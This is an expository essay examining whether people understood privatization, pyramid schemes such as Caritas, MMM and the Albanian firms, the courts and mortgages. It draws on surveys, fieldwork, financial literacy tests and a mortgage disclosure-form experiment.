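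Distrust is not always accurate. Most Russians thought that a range of everyday public services were corrupt, but Rose and Mishler (2010), in *Experience versus perception of corruption*, warn against using such opinions to measure how much corruption there is. A patient who has never paid a bribe may assume, perhaps wrongly, that her clinic is corrupt because she has read about a corrupt minister. To find out whether distrust reflects understanding, researchers have to compare it with people's experiences with each service. Russians probably knew something about how each service worked if they distrusted the ones that demanded bribes more than the others, whereas equal distrust of all of them probably came from a general opinion of the state.

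Trust and approval can also rise without anybody understanding more. *Russia Transformed*, by Rose, Mishler and Munro, used Barometer surveys from 1992 to 2005 and found that the passage of time did most to build support for Russia's new regime, even though the regime did not provide the democracy that most citizens wanted. People may have got used to the regime or stopped expecting anything better. Support for the regime also differed from satisfaction with the government. In January 2005, less than a year after Vladimir Putin's re-election, Rose found that a growing share of Russians were dissatisfied with it.

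### Who wanted privatization revised

In the autumn of 2006, interviewers asked 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries what should happen to most privatized companies. People could choose one of four answers:

- leave the companies with their current owners
- leave them with their owners, provided that the owners pay what the assets are worth
- take them back and keep them in state hands
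- take them back and privatize them again in a more transparent way

Denisova, Eller and colleagues (2009), in *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?*, counted the last two answers as support for revising privatization. On average, 46.7% of people chose one of them, with shares ranging from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan. In 11 countries, a majority did.

These figures depend on how one counts the people who wanted owners to pay more. Denisova and colleagues treated them as accepting the status quo. An earlier paper on the same survey, *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues), describes support for revision as overwhelming, presumably because it counts them as supporters of revision. It also reports that most people preferred to leave firms in private hands. Many of the critics, then, objected to the price the owners had paid or the way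 they had got the firms, not to private ownership itself. That complaint is more specific than one would expect from people who had no idea what had happened.

People's opinions largely matched their interests. Other things being equal, entrepreneurs were 5.1 percentage points less likely than others to want privatization revised, and managers and professionals were 4.1 points less likely. People who had gone short of food, waited for unpaid wages or sold belongings to get by were more likely to want revision. In the earlier paper, Denisova and colleagues trace this to a belief that privatization had been unfair. People with few skills and assets, by contrast, tended to prefer state ownership itself. Education made little difference, although university graduates were less likely than everyone else to want revision. This suggests that opposition did not come mainly from ignorance, because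 in that case each extra level of schooling should have reduced it.

Denisova and colleagues were most interested in whether democracy changed these opinions. Democratic governments might tax the winners and compensate the losers, which would bring the two groups' views closer together. Or democracy might stop officials from seizing profits, so that people with business skills gained more from reform and had more reason to defend it. The results fit the second possibility. In democratic, well-governed countries, entrepreneurs and professionals were much less likely than others to want revision. In autocratic and badly governed countries there was no significant difference, apparently because entrepreneurs who expected officials to take their profits had no more reason to defend the system than their employees did.

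The survey has limits. It asked about "most" privatized companies, so respondents could not judge companies separately, for example by approving of a bakery's new owner but objecting to an oil company's. It did not ask factual questions about privatization, so it does not measure how much people knew. Citizens' feelings about reform may also affect their country's democracy, rather than only being affected by it.

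Neither the number of years since privatization nor the method used made a consistent difference to how many people wanted it revised. If people had objected because privatization was new and bewildering, their objections should have faded as they got used to it. But this is a weak test, because most of these countries privatized within a few years of each other.

### Whether forcing reform through did lasting damage

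If many Russians had good reasons to distrust the state, those reasons may go back to how the reforms began. Gaber, Polishchuk and colleagues (2019), in *Chronicles of a Democracy Postponed*, argue that Russia's leaders suppressed democracy in the early 1990s to get unpopular reforms through quickly. With fewer democratic checks, a small group of rich businessmen could shape the new institutions to benefit themselves. Ordinary people learned from living under these institutions that taking part in public life was not worthwhile, and the institutions survived because few citizens demanded anything better. Gaber and colleagues support this with data from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions every few years.

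On this account, Russians came to understand their new institutions quite well. They learned that contesting those institutions was pointless, so better explanations of how the government worked would not have made them more active citizens.

Poland and Estonia both reformed fast and stayed democratic, so the suppression in Russia was not simply a result of reforming quickly. Poland freed most prices in January 1990, nearly two years before Russia did. Estonia introduced its own currency in June 1992, held a free election that September and opened its economy to foreign trade. Voters in both countries later removed the reformers, but neither country went back to a planned economy. Post-communist parties won Poland's election in 1993, and Austin and colleagues think they won because voters felt the gains from reform had been shared unfairly. Estonia's reformers lost power in 1995.

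The comparison is less clear than it looks, though. Poland freed prices quickly but privatized its large firms slowly, so Poles had longer to argue about who should own them. Estonia restored citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation of 1940 and to their descendants. About a third of its residents, mostly Russian speakers, therefore could not vote in the 1992 national election, although they had some of the strongest reasons to oppose the reforms. The Czech Republic may be a better example, since it privatized quickly with vouchers, remained democratic and had the lowest demand for revision in 2006.

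All three countries also had advantages that Russia lacked. They could hope to join the European Union, which required its members to be democracies. They could look back on independent statehood between the world wars, although democracy had not lasted in Poland or Estonia. They also had no oil and gas wealth on Russia's scale for insiders to fight over. Any of these advantages could explain why their leaders tolerated elections and why their citizens kept taking part.

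Timing is also a problem for the argument. Two-thirds of Russians already relied mainly on themselves in July 1991, before Yeltsin had extra powers or any oligarchs had captured anything, and the share later rose modestly, to about 80%. More damage may have come after 2000. *How Russians Learned to Stop Dreaming and Love the Past*, an opinion essay by Inozemtsev, describes how the authorities ended elections for regional governors, banned electoral coalitions and made it harder for parties to register or win seats. Inozemtsev also thinks that by then most Russians considered the chance to take part in politics the least valuable thing the 1990s had given them. His account agrees with Gaber and colleagues about the 1990s, but it also means that a survey from the 2010s picks up the effects of both decades.

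Researchers could separate the effects of economic hardship and the suppression of democracy by comparing Russians' survey answers from 1990, 1995 and 1999, before most of the later restrictions, with answers from Ukraine. Ukraine's economy collapsed just as badly, but its voters replaced their president in the 1994 election. If interest in public life fell much further in Russia, hardship alone could not explain it, and the case that suppressing democracy did the damage would be much stronger.

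## What fieldwork found about privatization and pyramid schemes

In 2006, a large majority of the people interviewed across the post-communist countries wanted privatized companies taken back or their owners made to pay what the assets were worth. We cannot learn from this how a Russian reasoned in 1992 when she had to decide what to do with her voucher. Anthropologists and sociologists who lived in a town for months, interviewed people at length or sat through court hearings can follow such reasoning more closely, including parts that no questionnaire would have asked about. But they talk to few people, often those they happen to meet, so they usually cannot say how common the reasoning was.

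### From vouchers to managers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen, including children, could pay 25 roubles for one voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Officials set the face value by dividing about 1.4 trillion roubles' worth of state property among some 148 million people, which comes to about 9,500 roubles each, and rounding up. They used book values that ignored the year's inflation, so the face value was a poor guide to what a voucher would buy.

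The holder could sell the voucher for cash, hand it to an investment fund in return for shares in the fund, or exchange it for shares in a firm. At a typical auction, people handed in vouchers without naming a price, and the organizers divided the shares on offer by the number of vouchers. If a firm offered 100,000 shares, each voucher bought five shares when 20,000 vouchers came in, but only two when 50,000 did. Nobody knew the price until the bidding closed. Gazprom, the gas monopoly, sold its shares region by region, and a voucher bought many times more shares in Perm than in Moscow.

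About 45 million vouchers went to more than 600 investment funds, many of which later disappeared or paid nothing. Perhaps a quarter of holders sold their vouchers, often for the equivalent of $10 or less, although Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, had predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. Most of the others took shares, often in the firm where they or a relative worked. Selling could make sense for a family that had just lost its savings to inflation, so the sales alone do not show that people misunderstood vouchers.

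Employees also had rights that other citizens lacked. The workforce of a larger firm chose among three plans. In about three-quarters of firms, it chose the one that let workers and managers together buy 51% of the voting shares, which on paper gave the workers control of the firm. They paid 1.7 times book value, which was very little after inflation.

In practice, managers usually controlled the privatized firms. They kept the register of shareholders, knew what the firm owned and decided who kept a job. They could buy shares from workers who had gone months without wages, and they warned the others that an outside owner would dismiss people. Workers rarely won board seats, even in firms they largely owned. A worker who sided with her director against outsiders may have judged the outsiders correctly but overlooked what the director stood to gain.

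Romanians had a similar experience with the property certificates their government gave them. According to the anthropologist Verdery's *Faith, Hope, and Caritas in the Land of the Pyramids* (1995), many sold theirs without understanding that the certificates could become stock in profitable firms. In 1994 the government planned to count only one certificate per citizen, which would have hurt those who had bought up other people's certificates. Verdery suspected that rival groups of insiders were fighting over the plan.

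### Who could have stopped loans-for-shares

Unlike voucher privatization, the loans-for-shares scheme gave ordinary Russians no decision to make. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed it to the cabinet in March 1995, and Yeltsin authorized it by decree that August. In November and December, banks bid to lend the government money against its stakes in twelve companies. The loans totaled about $800 million. If the government did not repay a loan by September 1996, the lender could sell the stake and keep 30% of any gain.

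The banks that ran the auctions often won them. Potanin's bank handled the auction for Norilsk Nickel, a huge metals company, with a starting price of $170 million. A company backed by a rival bank offered $355 million, but the organizers disqualified the bid, and Potanin's side won with $170.1 million. After the government failed to repay the loans, most of the lenders sold the stakes to companies connected to them.

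The losing bankers understood the scheme best. They protested loudly, but they had wanted the same companies on the same terms, and the auction results stood. Parliament could object, but the president was acting by decree. State auditors could publish criticism but could not reverse a sale. Voters had the best chance to stop the scheme, because the 1996 presidential election came after the loans but before the lenders could sell the stakes. A Communist victory might have undone the deals, which gave the lenders a strong reason to pay for Yeltsin's campaign.

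The political scientist Daniel Treisman later argued that this risk makes the prices look less absurd, since the buyers might have lost everything. Even if he is right, no ordinary citizen could have gone to court to test whether the prices were fair.

### Eight for one

In April 1992, a Romanian named Ioan Stoica moved a business called Caritas, unrelated to the Catholic charity, to the city of Cluj. A depositor paid in at least 20,000 lei, about $20. Three to four months later, a local newspaper printed her name and she could collect eight times her money. Caritas had no investments that could earn such returns, and it paid earlier depositors with later depositors' money.

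To pay one depositor who put in a single sum and wants her cash after three months, the scheme needs eight new deposits of the same size. Three months later it owes those eight people 64 deposits, and after a year it needs 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096. Many Romanians left their winnings in, however. Biberaj, Mueser and colleagues (1997), in *Land Mines on the Road to Market Economies in Romania and Albania*, estimate that depositors reinvested between 50% and 90% of what Caritas owed them, and probably closer to 90%. The table shows how many new deposits Caritas needed for each original one:

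| Months since first deposit | Everyone takes the cash | Depositors leave 90% in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 512 | 51 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 410 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 1.7 million |

Reinvestment cut the need for new money to a tenth, but that need still grew eightfold every three months, so reinvestment delayed the collapse by only a little over three months. Biberaj and colleagues calculate that Caritas took in 200 to 250 billion lei in July 1993, or 12% to 15% of what Romania's economy produced that month. Three months later, it would have needed roughly the country's whole monthly output. Caritas stopped regular payments on 5 November, and the last people to receive the full eightfold return had deposited on 4 July.

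Romanian newspapers warned readers by publishing the mathematics of the scheme while it was still growing. *An Arrangement of Distrust* (Istrate, 2022) reports participants' accounts of family arguments about it. When the relatives who wanted to take the chance won, the family put its savings in, saying hopefully, "we can't be the first to lose!"

That reasoning was not necessarily foolish. Prices in Romania were rising by 250% to 300% a year, or about 40% in three months, so a depositor who got back eight times her money could buy between five and six times as much as before. She could expect to come out ahead on average if she thought her chance of being paid was better than about 18%. Biberaj and colleagues met investors, generally the more educated ones, who knew that Caritas would fail and hoped that others would bear the losses. The residents of Cluj, who had joined early, did gain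 as a group. People could work out from the arithmetic that the scheme would collapse, but the date depended on how many others joined and how much money they left in, which only Stoica was in a position to know.

### Money from nowhere

Verdery was in Transylvania to study the return of collective farmland, but everyone was talking about Caritas, and a friend deposited some money for her. She asked people where the returns came from. Some believed that Stoica bought furniture, sold it in the West for hard currency and profited from the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates. Few could say why he had chosen furniture, except that it had to be something valuable that Westerners would buy. But people had seen furniture become scarce or extremely expensive in Romanian shops, and the story explained why.

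Others thought Caritas was laundering money from drugs, from arms and oil smuggled to Serbia, or from the old Communist Party. Verdery herself leaned towards the laundering explanation. She noted that Stoica set no upper limit on withdrawals, which was strange for a pyramid scheme but would have helped someone launder large sums quickly. She added that her Romanian friends had evidently taught her to look for conspiracies.

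Biberaj and colleagues also heard about laundering, but they doubt that such stories persuaded many people to invest. Most of those who expected Caritas to last had no consistent explanation and trusted it because it had paid so far. One man reasoned that because it had outlived earlier schemes, it would last indefinitely. If explanations mattered as much as Verdery's account suggests, people with different explanations should have deposited different amounts or withdrawn at different times, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

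Officials did little to help people understand the schemes. Two directors of the public finance office said that Caritas was neither gambling nor banking but an activity nobody had yet defined, and that they had no power to verify whether its registration was legal. The police chief of Cluj called Caritas immoral. A police chief in eastern Romania told Istrate that he could act only once such a scheme had failed to pay somebody. Even scholars disagree about the law. Verdery writes that the Supreme Court had banned these schemes in 1992, while Istrate describes a ruling against one firm in Cluj that did not affect the others.

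Without a clear rule, many people took their cue from those in power. The mayor of Cluj rented Caritas offices, praised it and appeared with Stoica on national television, which set off the last large wave of deposits. One politician claimed that 260 members of parliament had put money in. This was reasonable evidence that the authorities would not close Caritas soon, but not that it could pay depositors.

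We cannot tell how many Romanians reasoned in each of these ways. Verdery calls her sample "serendipitous", and most of the newspapers she clipped were hostile to Caritas. Biberaj and colleagues interviewed more than 100 investors, mainly through personal contacts in Cluj. They argue that Romanians who distrusted officials would speak more frankly to an acquaintance than to a pollster. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the sample representative. The sociologist Achim Mihu ran a survey in which 68% of respondents agreed that Caritas would survive, but he distributed the questionnaire through the newspaper that printed the winners' names, and its readers were not typical of Romanians.

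Even the number of depositors is unknown. Estimates range from two to eight million, partly because supporters of Caritas counted each deposit as a separate person. In one month, according to Stoica's own figures, 1,109,000 people held 6,892,811 places on the list, or about six each. Verdery cautiously estimates that at least 21% of households took part.

### MMM and the Albanian firms

Russia's best-known pyramid scheme, MMM, sold shares in itself and claimed to be investing in privatization. Its founder, Sergei Mavrodi, set the price at which MMM would buy back its shares and raised it repeatedly during the first half of 1994. Estimates of the number of investors range from one or two million to the ten million Mavrodi claimed. Russians who had just received vouchers had little experience to help them tell a share in a real firm from a share in MMM, and at first MMM paid far better.

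The authorities moved against Mavrodi for tax evasion, not fraud, and the scheme collapsed that summer. It paid old investors with new investors' money, so it had to fail with or without a raid. But many shareholders blamed the government, and they had some evidence, since payments had stopped around the time the tax police arrived. Their slogan, according to Verdery, was "Trust MMM, don't trust the bureaucrats", and in October voters near Moscow elected Mavrodi to parliament.

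Albania's schemes were much larger relative to the country's size. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis 2000), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts their debts at almost half of gross domestic product (GDP), which matches the $1.2 billion they owed by November 1996. But the debts it lists for the main companies add up to $1.7 billion, or 64% of GDP. The companies for which it has figures had 1.7 million creditors in total, equal to 51% of the population, though this counts people twice if they put money into two schemes.

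The schemes were also harder to recognize than Caritas. The largest, VEFA, offered 8% a month, so its debt to a depositor would grow about 2.5-fold in a year, compared with 4,096-fold under Caritas's terms. VEFA owned supermarkets, a cruise ship and a television station, so it looked to customers like a successful business. When administrators took over, however, it owed depositors about $250 million, excluding interest, and had assets of $30 million at a generous estimate.

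Many Albanians believed that smuggling paid for the returns, and until the end of 1995 they may have been partly right. Traders were moving oil and other goods through Albania to Yugoslavia in breach of United Nations sanctions, and people generally believed that some of the companies were involved, though Jarvis says this cannot be proved. After the UN suspended the sanctions that December, the smuggling explanation still sounded convincing but had become a poor reason to invest. A month later, the companies raised their interest rates to 6% a month, perhaps because they needed new deposits to replace income from smuggling.

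In 1996 new schemes opened, and the interest rates on offer climbed. By November, a company called Xhafferi was offering to treble people's money in three months, a rate that multiplies a debt by 81 in a year. Farmers sold their livestock and families sold their homes to invest. According to the Tirana Times, an employer who offered twice the public-sector wage could not hire anyone, and people told him they earned more from the schemes.

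The governor of Albania's central bank wanted the companies closed, but the chief prosecutor decided that the banking law did not cover them, and the justice ministry refused to interpret it. The government told the public that companies with real investments were different from "pure pyramid schemes", although all the companies were insolvent. Until mid-1996, the IMF and the World Bank had also considered the companies useful informal lenders. When the IMF later warned the public, Albanians accused it of trying to close the country's most successful firms.

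Payments began to fail in November. In January 1997, the bankruptcy of Gjallica, based in the southern city of Vlore, set off riots that spread across the south. Soldiers and police deserted, looters took almost a million weapons, and the government resigned in March. About 2,000 people died in the violence.

Biberaj and colleagues note that people blamed the government even though many had known that the schemes were unsound. They had some reason to, since several of the companies had contributed to the ruling party's 1996 campaign and the prime minister had accepted a medal from VEFA that November. Albanians also had few peaceful ways to hold anyone responsible, because they widely believed that the last election had been rigged and the courts were corrupt.

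Romania had no comparable unrest. Some 600,000 investors there sued for compensation, so they at least had a legal way to pursue their grievances. But the average late deposit in Caritas was less than two months' pay, while many Albanians had put in everything they had. The difference in losses could explain the difference in violence even if the lawsuits had no effect.

### Favours, plots and insiders

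Many Albanians deposited money in the pyramid schemes through brokers. *Ponzi Schemes*, by the anthropologist Musaraj, shows a page from one broker's record book, which lists his creditors by name and the sums he placed for them in lek, drachmas, lire and deutschmarks. People who could not read a company's accounts could judge the broker, but knowing him did not help them judge whether the company was solvent.

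Russians had relied on personal contacts long before 1991. In *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), the sociologist Alena Ledeneva studied *blat*, the use of friends and acquaintances to get scarce goods or avoid official procedures. Her interviews, many of them in Novosibirsk, suggest that after communism, when money could buy sausage and shoes, contacts became more useful for getting jobs, loans, licences and information about which rules officials would enforce. People readily described what others did as *blat* but called their own favours helping a friend. A survey asking how often they used *blat* would therefore have missed much of it, whereas Ledeneva could ask about particular favours.

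Someone can learn from a contact in the tax office exactly what to do without learning why the rule exists or who made it. The knowledge also stayed within the network, so people with well-placed friends could manage the new institutions quite well, while those whose friends were as poor and powerless as they were gained much less.

Serguei Oushakine, an anthropologist from Barnaul in Siberia, returned there in the early 2000s, after factories had closed and savings had disappeared. In *The Patriotism of Despair* (2009), he reports that some people blamed these losses on a hidden plan by financiers, foreigners or both. He interprets such stories as attempts to connect events that otherwise seemed to be no one's doing. Many of the people he studied were veterans, mothers of dead soldiers and political activists, who had unusual reasons to look for someone responsible.

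These stories did assign responsibility, and they were sometimes close to the truth. A few bankers and officials had arranged loans-for-shares in private. But people can blame a hidden plot just as easily when a factory goes bankrupt for lack of customers as when insiders steal it, and doing so gives them no official to petition and no rule to challenge.

Insiders could also take over a firm openly, by following the rules. *Misuse of Institutions* (Polishchuk, 2012) examines how people use institutions for purposes their designers never intended. One example is Russia's 1998 bankruptcy law, which let a creditor take a firm to court over a debt of only a few thousand dollars that was three months overdue. The law was supposed to discipline firms that did not pay their debts, but raiders bought up small debts of healthy companies, found a cooperative judge and administrator, and took control.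 A worker who read the law carefully would have learned how bankruptcy was meant to work but would have been misled about what was happening to her employer.

### Ordinary courts

Many Russians still used the courts, as Kathryn Hendley, an American scholar of Russian law, found for *Everyday Law in Russia* (2017). She observed hearings, ran focus groups and used survey data. Much of her material concerns the justice-of-the-peace courts, which Russia introduced around 2000 for small claims, simple divorces and minor offences. People regularly brought cases there without a lawyer, and judges mostly decided them by the law. When a neighbour's pipe flooded their flat, people usually tried to agree on compensation first. Many who decided not to sue did so because of the time and trouble involved, rather than because they feared a corrupt judge.

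The same people could doubt that a court would be fair when someone powerful cared about the result. The best-known example was the prosecution of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose bank had acquired the oil company Yukos through loans-for-shares and who later fell out with Putin. People who believed that the Kremlin could decide his case, but that a local judge would decide one about a leaking pipe, had a fairly precise understanding of how the courts worked. A survey question about trust in "the courts" would not have separated these two beliefs.

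Hendley's findings also count against the idea that Russians were too bewildered or distrustful to use any new institution. Small claims have few rules and produce a result within weeks or months, and neighbours can describe how theirs went, so people could learn from them much sooner than from a share in a privatized factory. But Hendley studied a calmer period, long after the shock of 1992, so time may have helped as much as the simplicity of the courts. Asking people who won small claims in those years what had become of their vouchers would have helped to separate the two explanations.

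## What tests and experiments show about understanding finance

Few surveys after the fall of communism tested whether people knew how a share or a voucher worked. Financial knowledge is easier to test because many questions have a right answer, such as whether a loan carries a penalty for early repayment. Economists have quizzed the public on interest and risk, compared borrowers' beliefs about their mortgages with lenders' records, and run an experiment on loan forms. Most of this work was done after 2000, so it cannot show whether Americans understood finance better in 1980.

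Researchers have tested how well borrowers understand their contracts much more than how well they understand the financial system. A borrower who understands her contract knows what she owes, when it is due, and what could change the amount. To understand the system, she would also have to know who profits from her loan, who can change its terms, and why lenders all over the country might stop lending in the same month.

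### Three questions about money

The economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell wrote a short set of questions for the 2004 Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, as they describe in *Financial Literacy and Planning*. Three of them have become the standard test of financial literacy. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. You put $100 in a savings account that pays 2% a year and leave it there for five years. Will you have more than $102, exactly $102 or less than $102?
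2. Your savings account pays 1% a year and inflation is 2%. After a year, will the money in the account buy more than today, the same or less?
3. True or false: a single company's stock is usually a safer investment than a stock mutual fund, which holds shares in many companies.

The answer to the first question is more than $102. The account reaches $102 after one year and keeps growing, so the question can be answered without calculating the exact figure (100 × 1.02⁵, or $110.41). In the second, $100 becomes $101, but goods that cost $100 now cost $102, so the money buys about 1% less.

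The third statement is false. Suppose ten companies each have a one-in-ten chance of going bankrupt, independently of the others. Someone who puts all her money in one company has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. If she divides it equally among the ten, she still loses a tenth on average, but her chance of losing everything is one in ten billion. Real companies often get into trouble together, so a fund is riskier than this. Buyers of pooled mortgages relied on similar reasoning before 2008, and many underestimated how many borrowers could default at once.

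About a third of the older Americans in the 2004 survey answered all three questions correctly, according to Conversable Economist's *Financial Literacy* (2014). Someone guessing at random would do so one time in 18. In a later survey that was not limited to people over 50, 43% got all three right, according to Kiplinger's *Quiz*. The two groups differ too much for the higher figure to show that people improved.

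A survey that has asked American adults the same 28 questions every year since 2017 is a better guide to the trend. *The 2025 TIAA-GFLEC Study Found That Americans Have Made Zero Financial Literacy Progress* (Beren, 2026) gives the average score as 49% in both 2017 and 2025. *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it fell to 47% in January 2026, the lowest yet. It has never been above 52%. The share of people who answered seven or fewer questions correctly rose from 20% in 2017 to 25% in 2026, while the share who answered at least 22 correctly hardly changed. Scores were flat for most of the decade and then dipped, mainly because more people knew very little.

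The 2026 survey of 3,602 adults included questions close to the standard three:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do savings earning 2% buy more or less after a year of 3% inflation? | 48% | 25% | 25% |
| Is a mutual fund usually safer than a single stock? | 54% | 10% | 35% |
| How long does an unpaid $1,000 debt at 20% a year take to double? | 40% | 29% | 30% |

At 20% annual interest, a $1,000 debt grows to $1,200, $1,440, $1,728 and then $2,074. It doubles in less than four years, so the right answer was "less than 5 years". Someone who forgets that interest is charged on interest adds $200 a year, gets exactly five years, and picks the wrong answer.

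Giving a wrong answer is probably more dangerous than admitting ignorance. Most people who answered the question about mutual funds were right, and most of the others knew that they did not know, so they had a reason to ask someone. But more than four in ten of those who answered the debt question were wrong. People also tend to overrate themselves. In a study summarized by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011), almost 70% of respondents thought they knew more about finance than the median person, when only half of them can.

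Americans scored best on borrowing and worst on risk, where they answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2026. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn when they find out quickly that they were wrong. A borrower gets a bill every month, while someone who takes a foolish risk may be lucky for years. Baby boomers did much better than the youngest adults on insurance (53% against 25%) but only slightly better on risk (39% against 33%). However, these gaps may reflect when people grew up rather than their age, and ten years of surveys are too few to separate the two.

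The latest comparable worldwide figures are much older. They come from 2014, when the polling company Gallup, working for the ratings agency Standard & Poor's, asked people in more than 140 countries about interest, inflation and risk. About a third of adults showed an understanding of at least three of the four concepts tested. The share was 57% in the United States and, two decades after Caritas, 22% in Romania.

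These scores are a poor measure of how well people understand an institution. Someone can explain compound interest without knowing the terms of her own mortgage, or know those terms thoroughly and fail the question about mutual funds because she has never owned one. The tests measure skills that help people understand financial contracts. If products become more complicated while these skills stay the same, people will understand less of what they sign, but their scores will not change.

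AI could make up for some of this, but so far the people who most need help use it least. Yakoboski and colleagues found that 26% of adults with very high scores had asked an AI tool about personal finance, compared with 14% of those with very low scores. The relationship held after they controlled for age, income and other characteristics.

### What borrowers knew about their own mortgages

Federal Reserve economists Brian Bucks and Karen Pence compared what mortgage borrowers said about their loans in a 2001 survey with what lenders reported (*Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?*, 2008). The survey included 1,562 households with fixed-rate mortgages and 238 with adjustable-rate ones, whose interest rate changes with the market. They conclude that most borrowers knew the basic terms, but that many with adjustable rates underestimated how much their rate could change, or did not know.

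Borrowers and lenders agreed on simple matters. Fixed-rate loans made up 83% to 86% of the total in lenders' records and 87% in borrowers' reports. They disagreed about the cap, the most that the rate can rise at one adjustment. Slides by Pence, *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, show that 40% of borrowers with adjustable rates thought theirs could rise by no more than one percentage point at a time, but according to lenders this was true of 1.5% of such loans. The most common cap was two points, and 18% of the loans had no limit on how far the rate could rise at one adjustment.

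The difference can be expensive. A 30-year loan of $200,000 that starts at 5% costs about $1,070 a month. If the rate rises by one point after a year, the payment goes up to about $1,200, and if it rises by two, to more than $1,320.

Bucks and Pence could not match each borrower with her own loan. They compared the overall pattern of borrowers' answers with that in lenders' data, so opposite mistakes by different borrowers would have cancelled out. The sources also covered somewhat different loans. The 2006 version of the study, *Do Homeowners Know Their House Values and Mortgage Terms?*, explains that one source lacked lenders' details for about half of its mortgages, and that loans the original lender had sold were especially likely to be missing. But a gap between 40% and 1.5% is hard to explain by sampling, and 35% of the adjustable-rate borrowers said they did not know their cap.

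Pence tested whether these borrowers were rationally ignorant, meaning that they had not bothered to find out because it made little difference to them. If so, people with the most to lose should have known the most, but they knew the least. Among borrowers in the bottom half of the income distribution, 41% did not know their cap, compared with 25% in the top half. A rise in interest rates would have hit the poorer half harder. For the most exposed tenth of the poorer half, payments could have gone up by 13% of income or more, against 6% in the richer half.

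Borrowers with recent loans were less likely to know the cap, so forgetting alone does not explain the result. Of those who had taken out their loan in the last two years, 39% did not know it, compared with 30% of those with older loans. Some borrowers with older loans had presumably learned about the cap when their rate changed.

Pence thought two other explanations were more likely: the terms were hard to understand, and many borrowers cared mainly about the next few payments. Among people who could not have borrowed $3,000 from friends or family in an emergency, 48% did not know their cap, compared with 33% of the rest. Someone who badly needs a loan and has been turned down elsewhere may sign whatever she is offered. A clearer form would help borrowers understand the terms but do little to change their focus on the next few payments.

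### A better form

The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 and a 1974 law on the costs of buying a home required American lenders to give borrowers standard written disclosures. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007), two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, tested whether these disclosures worked and whether a different form would work better. Their experiment involved 819 people in 12 places who had recently taken out a mortgage. About half had borrowed from subprime lenders, which serve people with poor credit records.

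Each participant received forms for two invented fixed-rate loans and answered questions about them with the forms in hand. Half used the existing forms, and half used a new three-page form that Lacko and Pappalardo had designed, with all the main costs on the first page. Some participants saw simple loans, and others saw complex ones with features such as a balloon payment (a large sum due at the end) or a prepayment penalty (a charge for paying the loan off early).

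People with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the new form 80%. The table shows the share who got particular items wrong:

| What they could not identify | Existing forms | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front cost | 87% | 22% |
| That the loan included optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| That refinancing within two years would bring a penalty | 68% | 44% |
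| The amount borrowed | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| The interest rate | 32% | 20% |
| The balloon payment | 30% | 30% |
| The annual percentage rate, which includes some fees | 20% | 5% |

Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look, because the existing forms did not state the answer. People using those forms had to work out the total up-front cost themselves, while the new form printed it as a single figure. The existing forms also stated only that the borrower "may" have to pay a penalty, even though the lender knew whether she would. When both forms stated the answer plainly, as with the interest rate, the new one helped less. Nearly a quarter of the people who used the new form still could not tell which loan was cheaper, which is what a borrower most needs to know when choosing.

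Prime borrowers understood the existing forms almost as poorly as subprime borrowers, answering 62% of the questions correctly compared with 59.6%. The complexity of the loan mattered more than the type of borrower. With the existing forms, scores fell from 66% for simple loans to 56% for complex ones, while with the new form they fell only from 82% to 78%. So a good form can remove more than half of the extra difficulty that complexity causes, at least when people sit down and read it.

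Outside the experiment, borrowers may not read their loan papers. Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers in one Maryland county about their own loans. Almost all said at first that they were satisfied, but many discovered penalties, fees or balloon payments when they went through their papers with the interviewer. Some had looked for a loan without such features and were sure they had got one. One woman had carefully compared offers from three lenders, but found out only a few days before signing that her monthly payment left out property tax and insurance. Others had trusted a friend's recommendation or a helpful loan officer. This worked for some of them, but a loan officer who earns money from the loan is not neutral.

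A satisfaction survey would have missed all of this, because someone who does not know about a penalty has no reason to complain about it. The same could be true of any institution that people seem content with.

The experiment did not show that people with the new form would choose cheaper loans, and it left out adjustable-rate mortgages, whose terms had confused many of the borrowers Bucks and Pence studied. Reform was also slow. In 1996 Congress told two agencies to combine the two sets of disclosures into one form, but they replied that this would require a change in the law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the job to a new consumer agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisiting Mortgage Loan Disclosures Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. Lenders started using the combined form in October 2015, nineteen years after Congress first ordered it. By then,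 the subprime mortgage market had boomed and collapsed.

### When complexity pays

A study of European savings products suggests that some sellers had a reason not to make them clearer. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016 working paper, published as an article in 2017) examined 53,541 "structured products" that banks in 16 countries sold to the public between 2002 and 2010. These products pay a return set by a formula, usually one that depends on the stock market. Households put an estimated €1.45 trillion into the ones in the study.

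Jayanne 4, an investment product that the French bank Crédit Agricole sold in 2007, attracted more than €2 billion. It credited the investor with 5% for each of the first three years. In each of the next five, it credited another 5% only if the worst performer of four stock indexes was no lower than at the start. After eight years the investor got her money back, plus the larger of the sum of these credits and the average rise of the four indexes. The credits did not compound, so even all eight would have added up to 40%, or 4.3% a year. The product paid 16% in total, less than 2% a year.

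Célérier and Vallée used a program to measure the complexity of each formula in three ways, based on a standard description. The program counted the features, such as a cap on gains or an early end date; the scenarios, by looking for words such as "if" and "otherwise"; and the characters in the description. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period. The researchers also recorded the headline rate, the yearly return in the best case, which banks liked to advertise. It averaged 8.2%, while the benchmark interest rate was about 3.7%.

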